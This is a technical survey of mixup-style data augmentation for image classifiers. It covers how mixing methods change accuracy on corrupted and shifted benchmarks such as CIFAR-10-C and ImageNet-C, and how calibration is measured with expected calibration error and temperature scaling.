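# Mixup-style data augmentation and robustness to corrupted and shifted data

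## What mixup does, and how robustness and calibration are measured

Mixup is a method for training classifiers on blends of their training examples. The training program takes a weighted average of two images, pixel by pixel, and averages their labels in the same proportion. Given a blend of 70% cat image and 30% dog image, the network learns to output "70% cat, 30% dog". Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) proposed the method in *mixup* as a form of data augmentation that takes little extra computation. Data augmentation means enlarging a training set with altered copies of its examples. Other researchers later applied mixing inside the network's hidden layers, and combined mixup with noise and with image transformations such as rotation.

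Researchers are interested in these methods because ordinary image classifiers have two weaknesses. Their accuracy falls steeply on images unlike the training images. *NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports that a standard network is 76.1% accurate on clean photographs and 39.2% accurate on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged ones. Classifiers also tend to assign probabilities to their answers that are too high. Mixing affects both weaknesses, but reducing one does not guarantee reducing the other.

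### Logits, probabilities and loss

A classifier with $K$ classes turns an input $x$ into $K$ real numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, its logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the largest probability is the network's prediction, and that probability is its confidence. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

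A one-hot label is a vector with a 1 at the correct class and 0 everywhere else. Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_k y_k \log p_k$. With a one-hot label, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. In the example, it is about 0.41 if the first class is correct.

### The two formulas

Mixup draws two training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$ at random, together with a mixing weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and trains on

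$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j.$$

Cross-entropy also works with these softer labels. If $\lambda = 0.7$ and the pair comes from the first two classes, the label is (0.7, 0.3, 0) and the logits above give a loss of 0.71. The lowest possible loss on that example is 0.61, which a network reaches by outputting probabilities of exactly 0.7 and 0.3. In ordinary training, as *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) points out, cross-entropy reaches zero exactly when the network reproduces every training label with full certainty.

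Mixup takes only a few lines of code. Zhang and colleagues mix each minibatch (the small group of examples used in one training step) with a shuffled copy of itself. They also found that blending three or more examples took more computation without further gains, and that blending only examples of the same class did not produce mixup's gains.

The mixing weight comes from a Beta distribution, $\lambda \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha)$, with density proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}$, where $\alpha$ sets the mixing strength. At $\alpha = 1$ every weight is equally likely. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the density is U-shaped, and about two thirds of the draws land within 0.1 of 0 or 1, compared with a fifth at $\alpha = 1$. Only about 6% land between 0.4 and 0.6, so most mixtures are one image with a faint trace of another. As $\alpha$ goes to 0, mixup approaches ordinary training.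 At $\alpha = 8$ the weights cluster around one half, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

Mixup can therefore be a rather different treatment depending on $\alpha$, so it is worth checking the value before comparing results. Zhang and colleagues used 0.2 or 0.4 on ImageNet (1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes), where values between 0.1 and 0.4 helped and large ones made the network underfit. They used 1 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which hold small images in 10 and 100 classes. With an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18), mixup reduced the error from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100. With a 50-layer one (ResNet-50) on ImageNet, it reduced the error from 23.6% to 22.1% in a long training run, but only from 23.5% to 23.3% in a short one.

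### Empirical and vicinal risk

What training ought to minimise is the expected risk, the average loss over the whole distribution $P$ from which the data come. Nobody knows $P$. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training, puts the $n$ training examples in its place:

$$R_\delta(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

This quantity depends on the network's behaviour at $n$ points only, and a large network can make it tiny by memorising them.

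Vicinal risk minimisation, which Chapelle and colleagues introduced in 2000, replaces each training point with a distribution of virtual examples around it, called the vicinity $\nu(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y} \mid x_i, y_i)$, and averages the loss over samples from these distributions. A Gaussian vicinity adds random noise to $x_i$ and keeps the label. Flipping or slightly rotating a photograph is another way to generate virtual examples. Both methods assume that neighbours share a class, and flips and rotations also require knowing which changes preserve the class in a given dataset.

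Mixup's vicinity consists of the straight lines from one example to all the others, with the label changing linearly along each line. The method requires no knowledge of images, and Zhang and colleagues also applied it to speech spectrograms and tabular data. It does assume that labels should change this way between any two examples, which is hard to defend for images of a cat and a dog, for example. Zhang and colleagues argue that linear behaviour is among the simplest possible and reduces oscillations away from the training points. On CIFAR-10 they found that, between training images, a network trained with mixup less often predicts a class belonging to neither endpoint and has smaller gradients with respect to its input than one trained without it. This is mild evidence, since the mixup network was trained on such in-between points.

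A network that minimises the mixup loss sometimes, but not always, minimises the ordinary loss too. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which it does not, and proves that it does under mild conditions on the data. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a small example of the conflict. The input is either −1 or 1, and the label is positive a quarter of the time at −1 and three quarters of the time at 1. A logistic curve $\sigma(b + wx)$ trained in the ordinary way matches both frequencies exactly, with $b = 0$ and $w = \log 3$. Under mixup with $\alpha = 1$, the average mixed label at the blended input 0.5 is 0.625, but the curve gives 0.634. The average mixed label follows a straight line between the two inputs, and the curve lies above that line between 0 and 1 and below it between −1 and 0.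 The gradient of the mixup loss with respect to the slope $w$ is therefore positive, so flattening the curve lowers the loss.

A flatter curve gives probabilities closer to one half at −1 and 1, where the model had been exactly right. A more flexible model could meet both requirements here, so the example doesn't prove that deep networks behave this way. But it shows how mixing can make a classifier underconfident on unmixed data. Checking whether this happens requires a measure of calibration.

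### Expected calibration error

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every $p$, predictions made with confidence $p$ are correct with probability $p$. Of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. They found that a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 was far more confident than accurate, while LeNet, a small five-layer network of the 1990s, was close to calibrated. Part of their explanation is that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower the cross-entropy loss by raising its confidence.

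Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the mismatch into one number. It sorts $n$ test predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose 100 predictions fall into two bins. The first holds 60 predictions with mean confidence 0.9, of which 48 are correct. Its accuracy is 0.8, so the network is overconfident by 0.1 there. The second holds 40 with mean confidence 0.6, of which 28 are correct. Its accuracy is 0.7, so the network is underconfident by 0.1 there. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.10. Overconfidence contributes 0.06 of this and underconfidence 0.04.

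Because ECE uses absolute values, it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so an ECE of 0.10 on its own does not tell a user whether to trust the network more or less. This matters for mixup, which may turn one kind of error into the other. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists several signed alternatives, such as the entropic calibration difference, which is positive for an overconfident classifier and negative for an underconfident one. However, errors of opposite sign can cancel. In the example, the mean confidence over all 100 predictions is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.76, which makes the network look almost perfectly calibrated.

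The same cancellation happens inside a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. Putting all 100 predictions into a single bin lowers the ECE from 0.10 to 0.02, though the network is unchanged. Narrower bins reduce this cancellation but hold fewer predictions, so chance affects each gap more. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves, for a version of the ECE that squares the gaps, that the binned error is a weaker notion than the true error and that its estimate from a finite sample is biased. The bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of predictions. The 2025 review adds that a tiny change in one confidence can move a prediction into another bin and make the score jump.

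Two ECE values are thus comparable only if they were computed with the same binning and similar sample sizes. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can be useless. For example, on a dataset with two equally common classes, a classifier that gives each class a probability of 50% for every input is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the classes apart.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues also popularised temperature scaling, a simple repair that divides all logits of a trained network by one positive constant, written $z \mapsto z/T$ in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023). A $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a $T$ below 1 spreads them apart. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top probability is 0.67 without scaling, 0.51 with $T = 2$ and 0.87 with $T = 0.5$. Practitioners choose the $T$ that maximises the likelihood of the labels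 in a held-out set. Dividing by a positive constant preserves the order of the logits, so the predictions and the accuracy don't change. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses this property to compare models on an equal footing.

A single temperature $T$ moves every confidence in the same direction, so in the two-bin example any value that shrinks one gap widens the other. The method also relies on held-out examples that resemble the data on which the network will run. When the two differ, which is called distribution shift, accuracy and calibration both get worse, according to a 2019 comparison cited in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A temperature fitted on clean photographs may therefore be wrong for foggy ones.

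### The robustness benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the test sets that most of this literature uses. The test sets are meant to measure average accuracy, $\mathbb{E}_{c}\,[P(f(c(x)) = y)]$, over corruptions $c$ that cameras and weather produce. Adversarial robustness instead concerns the worst small change that an attacker can find. A network may do well on one measure and badly on the other.

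| Benchmark | Test images | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR test images under 15 corruption types, each at five severities | Corruption accuracy |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet validation images under the same 15 types and five severities | Corruption accuracy, or mean corruption error |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 artistic and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes | Accuracy |
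| ImageNet-P | Sequences of 30 or more frames under 10 slight perturbations | Mean flip rate |

The 15 corruptions form four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital damage (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on any of them, because the aim is to test a network on corruptions that are new to it. They supply four others for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

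Corruption accuracy is the plain average over all corruption types and severities. The original score, mean corruption error (mCE), divides a network's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, a 2012 network, and averages the results. mCE is easy to confuse with average error, but ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% and an average error on ImageNet-C of about 61%, going by the accuracy that Erichson and colleagues report. A relative version of mCE counts only the accuracy lost between clean and corrupted images. ResNet-50 scored 105% on this version, slightly worse than AlexNet, so its better results on corrupted images came from being better on all images.

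ImageNet-R tests a different kind of change, from ordinary photographs to renditions such as cartoons, origami, embroidery, tattoos and toys. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected the images mainly from Flickr and had crowd workers and then graduate students check them. The builders of the original ImageNet had told annotators to leave out paintings and drawings, so a network trained on it has seen few of them. ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs from ImageNet-R's 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

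ImageNet-P measures steadiness. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames on which the prediction changes:

$$FP = \frac{1}{m(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j^{(i)}) \neq f(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\right]$$

Noise frames have no natural order, so each is compared with the clean first frame. Dividing a network's value for each perturbation by AlexNet's and averaging over perturbations gives the mean flip rate, which is 58.0% for ResNet-50. The metric ignores correctness, so a network that gives every frame the same wrong label gets a perfect score.

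### Uneven corruptions and uneven severities

A model's average score on ImageNet-C depends on which 15 corruptions the benchmark includes. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) criticizes ImageNet-C for including three noises and four blurs but no occlusion, translation or rotation. Noise and blur make up nearly half of the score, which favours methods that help with fine-grained pixel damage. Erichson and colleagues' method adds noise during training, so they also report averages that exclude the noise corruptions.

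The severity levels in CIFAR-10-C are also a problem. In *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) find that accuracy at the same severity can differ by more than 40 percentage points between corruption types. At severity 1, which makes up a fifth of the benchmark, most baseline networks already score around 95%, close to the practical ceiling, which leaves little room to measure improvement.

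Their remedy is to reset the intensity of each corruption until residual networks reach a chosen accuracy. For CIFAR-10-C, the target accuracy falls from about 85% at severity 1 to 50% at severity 5, and for CIFAR-100-C it falls from 60% to 20% in steps of ten points. On the refined CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18's average accuracy is 86.0%, 79.0%, 70.0%, 61.8% and 51.6% at severities 1 to 5. At severity 5, its accuracy ranges from 46.6% on defocus blur to 54.7% on snow, a spread of eight points. The corruptions are less evenly matched in difficulty for deeper networks. ResNet-50's accuracy at severity 5 ranges from 39.7% on defocus blur to 57.2% on contrast, a spread of more than 17 points, and the differences might be larger still for a network of another design.

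Scores on the original and refined severities are not comparable. ResNet-18 averages 69.7% over the five refined levels, whereas Erichson and colleagues report 73.8% on the original CIFAR-10-C for a close variant of that network, trained without mixing. Even on what appear to be the original severities, Hu and colleagues get 75.5% for the same variant from a single training run, while Erichson and colleagues' five runs ranged only from 73.5% to 74.2%. The two groups' scores therefore differ by more than 1.5 percentage points even without mixing, so a method's advantage of that size means little unless one group trained both networks.

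## Which corruptions mixing input images helps with

Mixup is one of several ways to combine two training images. Models trained with the alternatives score similarly on clean photographs, but their scores on corrupted ones differ widely, depending on the type of corruption.

### Three ways to mix two images

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MergeMix*, describe mixing methods with one pair of formulas:

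$$\hat{x} = M \odot x_i + (1-M) \odot x_j, \qquad \hat{y} = \hat{\lambda}\, y_i + (1-\hat{\lambda})\, y_j$$

The mask $M$ has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. In mixup, every entry of the mask equals the mixing weight $\lambda$, which is also the label weight, so both images stay visible everywhere, each at reduced contrast.

CutMix (Yun and colleagues, 2019) pastes a rectangle from one image onto another. The mask is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 outside, and each image's label is weighted by its share of the area. A 16 × 16 patch of a dog photograph covers a quarter of a 32 × 32 cat photograph, so the label becomes 75% cat and 25% dog. Textures stay sharp because every pixel keeps its original value, but the patch hides part of the cat. Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) write in *InstructMixup* that the network has to learn to cope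 with missing evidence.

CutMix places its rectangle at random, so it may paste a patch of lawn from a photograph of a dog and still add 25% dog to the label. Puzzle Mix, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2020, is designed to avoid this. It uses gradients to estimate how important each region of an image is to the network (its saliency), then searches for a mask that keeps the important regions of both images. It can also move regions so that they don't cover each other. The mask determines the label weights. Computing saliency slows training and uses more compute.

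### Clean and corrupted accuracy side by side

Erichson and colleagues compared all three methods with ordinary training, using them as baselines for their own scheme, which adds noise and image transformations to mixing. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images, then on corrupted ones, for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets.

| Training | ImageNet / -C | CIFAR-10 / -C | CIFAR-100 / -C |
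|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 76.1 / 39.2 | 95.3 / 73.8 | 77.7 / 48.4 |
| Mixup | 77.5 / 46.2 | 95.8 / 80.4 | 79.7 / 54.2 |
| CutMix | 78.6 / 41.0 | 96.5 / 73.0 | 79.3 / 47.9 |
| Puzzle Mix | 78.7 / 44.6 | 96.5 / 84.1 | 79.4 / 57.4 |

Mixup raises corruption accuracy by about six to seven points on all three benchmarks. Puzzle Mix does better than mixup on the small CIFAR images but slightly worse on ImageNet-C. CutMix improves accuracy by less than two points on ImageNet-C and gives no improvement on the other two benchmarks.

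The CIFAR results are better controlled because the same group trained every network from scratch for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), with five random seeds per method. CutMix's five runs on CIFAR-10-C ranged from 71.8% to 73.9%, which overlaps with the range without mixing, so the small deficit may be chance. With a wider network, Wide-ResNet-28x2, CutMix scored 71.6% against 74.9% without mixing, and the ranges did not overlap. On CIFAR-100-C, the same network gained about one percentage point from CutMix.

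For ImageNet, Erichson and colleagues used publicly available models, whose training schedules may differ. Islam and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on one 100-epoch schedule and got clean accuracies of 76.8% without mixing, 77.1% with mixup, 77.2% with CutMix and 77.5% with Puzzle Mix. CutMix's advantage over no mixing was much smaller in their results than the 2.5 points in the table. Some of the 2.5 points may therefore come from longer or better-tuned training, and the same could be true of the ImageNet-C scores.

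Even so, clean accuracy is a poor guide to corruption accuracy. CutMix and Puzzle Mix tie at 96.5% on clean CIFAR-10 but differ by 11 points on CIFAR-10-C. CutMix beats mixup on clean ImageNet but scores five points lower on ImageNet-C. A likely reason is that clean test images contain the same cues as the training images, including fine textures that noise or compression destroys. A network that makes better use of these cues scores higher on clean images but has no advantage once they are gone.

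The gains also shrink when a network is fine-tuned for a new task. Erichson and colleagues fine-tuned their ImageNet models on the CIFAR datasets and tested them on the corrupted versions. The mixup model scored 78.6% on CIFAR-10-C, against 77.1% for the ordinary model, and 57.3% on CIFAR-100-C, against 57.1%. Puzzle Mix kept even less of its advantage. A mixup-trained network that is fine-tuned without mixing may therefore not keep the seven-point gain.

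### Gains by corruption type

The next table shows how many percentage points each method raises or lowers accuracy compared with ordinary training, using results from Erichson and colleagues. The ImageNet-C contrast figures are approximate because their baseline was calculated from the overall average.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C: mixup | CutMix | Puzzle Mix | ImageNet-C: mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
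| Gaussian noise | +12.2 | −16.9 | +30.1 | +11.2 | +6.7 |
| Shot noise | +9.1 | −17.0 | +22.5 | +9.9 | +7.1 |
| Impulse noise | +1.3 | −2.4 | +16.4 | +10.4 | +4.6 |
| Defocus blur | +5.6 | +1.1 | +3.8 | +3.1 | +1.4 |
| Glass blur | +16.1 | +5.6 | +24.4 | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Motion blur | +6.0 | +3.0 | +5.3 | +5.2 | +1.9 |
| Zoom blur | +6.5 | +0.9 | +4.5 | +4.9 | +0.7 |
| Snow | +5.9 | +5.1 | +7.6 | +9.5 | +1.6 |
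| Frost | +9.6 | +2.6 | +11.8 | +7.4 | +1.5 |
| Fog | +2.8 | +2.3 | +3.2 | +11.7 | +4.5 |
| Brightness | +0.6 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +3.4 | +2.3 |
| Contrast | +11.8 | +6.8 | +10.5 | about +11 | about +7 |
| Elastic distortion | +3.2 | +2.0 | +4.4 | +1.8 | −0.1 |
| Pixelation | +5.3 | +0.8 | +10.8 | +7.0 | −8.4 |
| JPEG compression | +2.8 | −7.8 | −2.3 | +5.2 | −2.2 |

On CIFAR-10-C, noise accounts for most of the differences between methods. If the three noise corruptions are excluded, CutMix beats ordinary training by about two points, and Puzzle Mix's lead over mixup shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.8. CutMix is also weak against much milder noise. On CIFAR-10-P, the CIFAR counterpart of ImageNet-P, white noise changed the CutMix network's prediction in 72% of comparisons, compared with 45% without mixing, 26% with mixup and 16% with Puzzle Mix.

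On ImageNet-C, by contrast, CutMix improves accuracy on all three types of noise but lowers it by 8.4 points on pixelation. The experiments on the two datasets differ in image size, network and training recipe, and the comparison doesn't show which of these explains the opposite results on noise.

Mixup doesn't lower accuracy on any corruption in the table, but it does worse than ordinary training in some other tests. On CIFAR-100-C, it is 2.9 points less accurate than ordinary training on impulse noise. On ImageNet-P, it makes predictions less steady when the image shifts, rotates or tilts. Its flip rate for small shifts is 51.2%, compared with 44.2% without mixing. Excluding noise, its mean flip rate is 58.7%, slightly worse than the 57.8% for ordinary training.

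### The frequency account

One explanation for such patterns is that different corruptions affect different spatial frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry the broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies carry edges and texture. Fog and changes in brightness or contrast mostly alter the low frequencies, which hold most of the energy in a photograph. Pixelation and JPEG compression mostly alter the high frequencies, and blur removes them. Noise affects all frequencies but obscures the high ones first because they are weaker.

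Erichson and colleagues, citing a 2019 study by Yin and colleagues, use this account to explain why adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, lowers ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 32.1%. They say it protects the network against changes in fine detail but makes it more sensitive to changes in broad structure.

Their results by corruption type only partly agree. Adversarial training cuts accuracy on fog from 45.8% to 6.2% and on contrast from about 39% to 8.5%. It raises accuracy on pixelation from 44.8% to 57.3% and on JPEG compression from 53.4% to 60.5%. These changes fit, but accuracy on noise should then rise too, and instead its average over the three noise types falls from 26.7% to 18.8%. The adversarially trained network's lower accuracy on clean images (63.9%) explains only part of this drop, because the network also keeps a smaller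 share of its clean accuracy under noise (29%) than the ordinary network does (35%).

The account also suggests that mixup should help most with corruptions that change an image's broad structure, because the second image in a blend adds mostly low spatial frequencies. The results for contrast fit this well. Lowering an image's contrast is equivalent to blending it with a uniform grey $g$, giving $\lambda x + (1-\lambda) g$, and contrast is among mixup's three largest gains on all three benchmarks, including +12.8 points on CIFAR-100-C. Fog has the largest gain on ImageNet-C.

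Mixup raises accuracy on CIFAR-10-C only slightly for fog and brightness, but accuracy on these was already 88% and 94% without mixing, which left less room to improve. Measuring the share of errors removed adjusts for this. Mixup removes 51% of the errors on contrast, 44% on frost, 24% on fog, 23% on Gaussian noise, 14% on JPEG compression and 3% on impulse noise. This order is roughly what the account predicts, although fog and Gaussian noise are nearly equal.

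The gains on noise are again the hardest to explain. On ImageNet-C, mixup gains about as much on each of the three types of noise as on fog and contrast. Its average gain on noise is 10.5 points there but only 2.6 on CIFAR-100-C, and the frequency content of noise alone can't explain this difference. It also isn't obvious why choosing regions by saliency should give Puzzle Mix 30 extra points on Gaussian noise.

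CutMix fits the frequency account about as loosely. It leaves the fine detail of both images intact, so it might teach a network to rely on texture. This would explain why CutMix does worse on noise and JPEG compression in CIFAR-10-C and on pixelation in ImageNet-C, but not why it does better on noise in ImageNet-C. I would trust the frequency account for contrast, but not for much else.

### Blended images in distillation

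In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) offer a narrower explanation, that mixing helps with corruptions that resemble blends of images. They studied knowledge distillation, in which a small student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger teacher. Their student was a version of MobileNetV2 with about 2.6 million parameters. The four teachers were the convolutional networks ConvNeXt-Large and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a 152-layer residual network (ResNet152V2) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), which cuts an image into square patches and relates them to one another. All four were trained on ImageNet and then, without mixing, on CIFAR-100.

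During the student's training, both networks received the same blended image $\tilde{x}$, with every mixing weight equally likely. The student minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the two outputs:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_t^T(\tilde{x}) \,\|\, p_s^T(\tilde{x})\right)$$

Here $p_t$ and $p_s$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, with all logits divided by a temperature $T = 2$. On CIFAR-100 the loss contained no true labels, so the teacher's probabilities for the blended image replaced mixup's averaged label.

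Medina and colleagues tested the students on six corruptions from CIFAR-100-C at all five severities. The table shows the difference in accuracy from a baseline student without a teacher, in percentage points averaged over the severities. The baseline's accuracy on uncorrupted images was 81.1%.

| Teacher | Student's clean accuracy | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Fog | JPEG | Contrast | Pixelation |
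|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 86.3% | +6.8 | +11.0 | +10.9 | +4.2 | +19.1 | +1.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.8% | +6.2 | +11.6 | +8.7 | +7.7 | +14.5 | +1.4 |
| ResNet152V2 | 84.1% | +9.3 | +6.3 | +5.8 | +6.1 | +9.0 | −0.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 81.1% | +5.5 | +3.7 | +3.1 | +0.7 | +10.3 | −4.7 |

The gains on contrast and fog grow with severity. With ConvNeXt-Large as teacher, accuracy at the highest severity rises from 26.9% to 65.9% on contrast and from 46.9% to 64.9% on fog. The gain on Gaussian noise shrinks from 13.9 points at severity 1 to 3.2 at severity 5, where the distilled student is only 9.3% accurate.

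Severe pixelation is the exception. The student of ConvNeXt-Tiny falls below the baseline from severity 2 onwards and is 10.0 points behind at severity 4. The student of ResNet152V2 falls below it from severity 3 and is 4.3 points behind at severity 4. The students of the two stronger teachers also fall behind at severity 4, but their reported accuracies match each other to two decimals from severity 2 onwards, so at least one of those rows is probably a copying error.

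Medina and colleagues explain the pattern by geometry. Blended photographs are smooth and dominated by broad structure, much like foggy or low-contrast images, so training on them prepares a model for fog and low contrast. Pixelation replaces small regions with blocks of uniform colour, which no blend of two photographs resembles. A model that has learned to use smooth transitions therefore does worse on pixelated images than one that has not.

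The contrast results support this explanation, but the fog results are less clear. Averaged over the four teachers, the gain is 13.2 points on contrast, 8.2 on motion blur, 7.1 on fog and 7.0 on Gaussian noise. The gain on fog is about the same as on noise, even though noise looks nothing like a blend. The student of ConvNeXt-Tiny gives the clearest comparison because its accuracy on clean images equals the baseline's, and it gains more on noise than on fog.

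The explanation also relies on the student behaving more linearly between images than its teacher. The measure of non-linearity is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NL}}(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(\lambda p(x_i) + (1-\lambda)p(x_j) \,\|\, p(\tilde{x})\right)\right]$$

which is zero if the output on a blend is always the matching average of the outputs on its two images. All four students score lower than their teachers. Medina and colleagues write that the gains in robustness follow the same ranking as these gains in linearity, but their own figures contradict this. The student of ResNet152V2 improves most on its teacher's linearity and comes only third in robustness. The ranking in robustness instead matches the students' clean accuracy.

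The experiment doesn't show how much mixing contributes to robustness, because the corruption test includes no student distilled without mixup. The paper also describes the baseline inconsistently, in one place as trained with mixup alone and in another as trained without it. On clean images, where students distilled with and without mixup can be compared, mixing raised the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Large's student from 82.8% to 86.3%. The failure on pixelation may not come from mixing. In experiments by Erichson and colleagues, mixup without a teacher improved average accuracy on pixelated images by five to seven points on all three benchmarks, though an average over severities could hide a loss at the highest ones.

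### Occlusion and vision transformers

If mixing helps most with damage that resembles the mixed training images, CutMix should do better than mixup on occluded (partly covered) images, since every CutMix image is a partly covered photograph. Jin and colleagues tested vision transformers on occluded images, hiding between 0% and 90% of each one.

CutMix helped more than mixup in these tests when part of the image was hidden. On CIFAR-100 with DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, mixup's advantage over ordinary training fell from 6.4 points on whole images to 2.1 points with half the image hidden, while CutMix's grew from 12.9 to 18.8 points. Puzzle Mix performed about as well as CutMix. On ImageNet with 80% of the image hidden, the larger DeiT-Small reached 51.7% accuracy without mixing, 51.5% with mixup and 56.0% with CutMix. Mixup held up better with ViT-Small on CIFAR-100, where its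 advantage over ordinary training was still 9.9 points with half the image hidden, but CutMix's was 14.7 points.

Some results of this test are odd, so small differences may not be meaningful. The accuracy of ViT-Small trained with MergeMix, the method Jin and colleagues propose, falls from 81.3% on whole images to 51.7% with half the image hidden, then rises to 64.8% with 80% hidden. Accuracy should not rise as more of the image is hidden, so the way the test hides regions may interact with the way MergeMix selects them.

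Results on clean images also vary between transformers. Islam and colleagues found that mixup lowered the CIFAR-100 accuracy of Swin-T, a transformer that compares patches within local windows, from 78.4% to 76.8%, while CutMix raised it to 80.6%. On ImageNet, both methods improved ViT-B, from 76.7% without mixing to 80.8% with mixup and 79.9% with CutMix.

Islam and colleagues' own method, InstructMixup, edits important patches of a single image with a generative model, overlays fractal textures, blurs the less important parts of each patch and blends the result back into the same image, so the label doesn't change. During training, they alternate it with mixup and CutMix, which combine two images. They report that InstructMixup outperforms nine mixing methods, including on corrupted and occluded images. The corruption result is harder to interpret because the network was trained on blurring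 similar to the benchmark's.

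## Mixing hidden features and adding noise

Some mixup methods also mix examples inside the network. Each layer of a deep network turns an image into a list of numbers, called its features or activations. Manifold mixup averages the features of two examples at one layer. Noisy Feature Mixup (NFM) does the same and then adds random noise to the average.

### Manifold mixup

Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, split a network $f$ at layer $k$ into two parts. The first part, $g_k$, turns the input into the features at layer $k$, and the second, $f_k$, turns those features into the output, so $f(x) = f_k(g_k(x))$. Layer 0 is the input itself. For each minibatch, the training program picks a layer at random from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of eligible layers and runs the images up to that layer. There it averages each example's features with those of a partner, averages the labels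 with the same weight, and runs the rest of the network on the result. Training minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),(x',y')}\,\mathbb{E}_{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{k \sim \mathcal{S}}\;\ell\bigl(f_k(\lambda g_k(x) + (1-\lambda) g_k(x')),\; \lambda y + (1-\lambda) y'\bigr)$$

Each example is mixed with one from a shuffled copy of the same minibatch, as in mixup. All examples in a minibatch share one layer and one mixing weight. Verma and colleagues found that drawing these separately for each example did not affect performance.

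Researchers mix hidden features because these may describe an image in more useful terms than pixels do. Blending the pixels of a digit tilted to the left and one tilted to the right gives two overlapping digits. If a layer stored the angle of tilt as a number, averaging the two angles would give an upright digit. Verma and colleagues tested an idealised version of this on synthetic images by mixing the known factors a program had used to draw them. This improved performance significantly, while mixing pixels did little for accuracy. They do not claim that real networks learn such tidy features.

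In manifold mixup, gradients flow back through the layers before the mixing point, so these layers can learn to produce features that mix well. Mixup can't do this because it mixes pixels, which are fixed. To test whether this matters, Verma and colleagues blocked the gradients at the mixing layer. The error of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was then 4.33%, compared with 2.95% for full manifold mixup, 3.82% for mixup and 4.83% without mixing. Blocking also gives the early layers fewer updates, which may account for some of the increase in error.

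### Flatter features

Verma and colleagues argue that manifold mixup "flattens" the features of each class, meaning they vary in fewer directions. Suppose a blend of one cat and one dog is labeled 50% cat, and a blend of a different cat and dog lands on the same point in feature space but is labeled 95% cat. No output can match both labels. The early layers can remove the conflict by moving the features until all blends that land on the same point have the same label.

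With two classes, a network can fit the mixed labels exactly using a single number per image. If the early layers put every cat at 1 and every dog at 0, a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog lands at 0.7, and the rest of the network only has to output that number. Verma and colleagues extend this to $d$ classes. They prove that if the network is flexible enough to represent any function, a layer of at least $d-1$ dimensions allows a perfect fit to all the mixed labels, and the part of the network after that layer is then linear.

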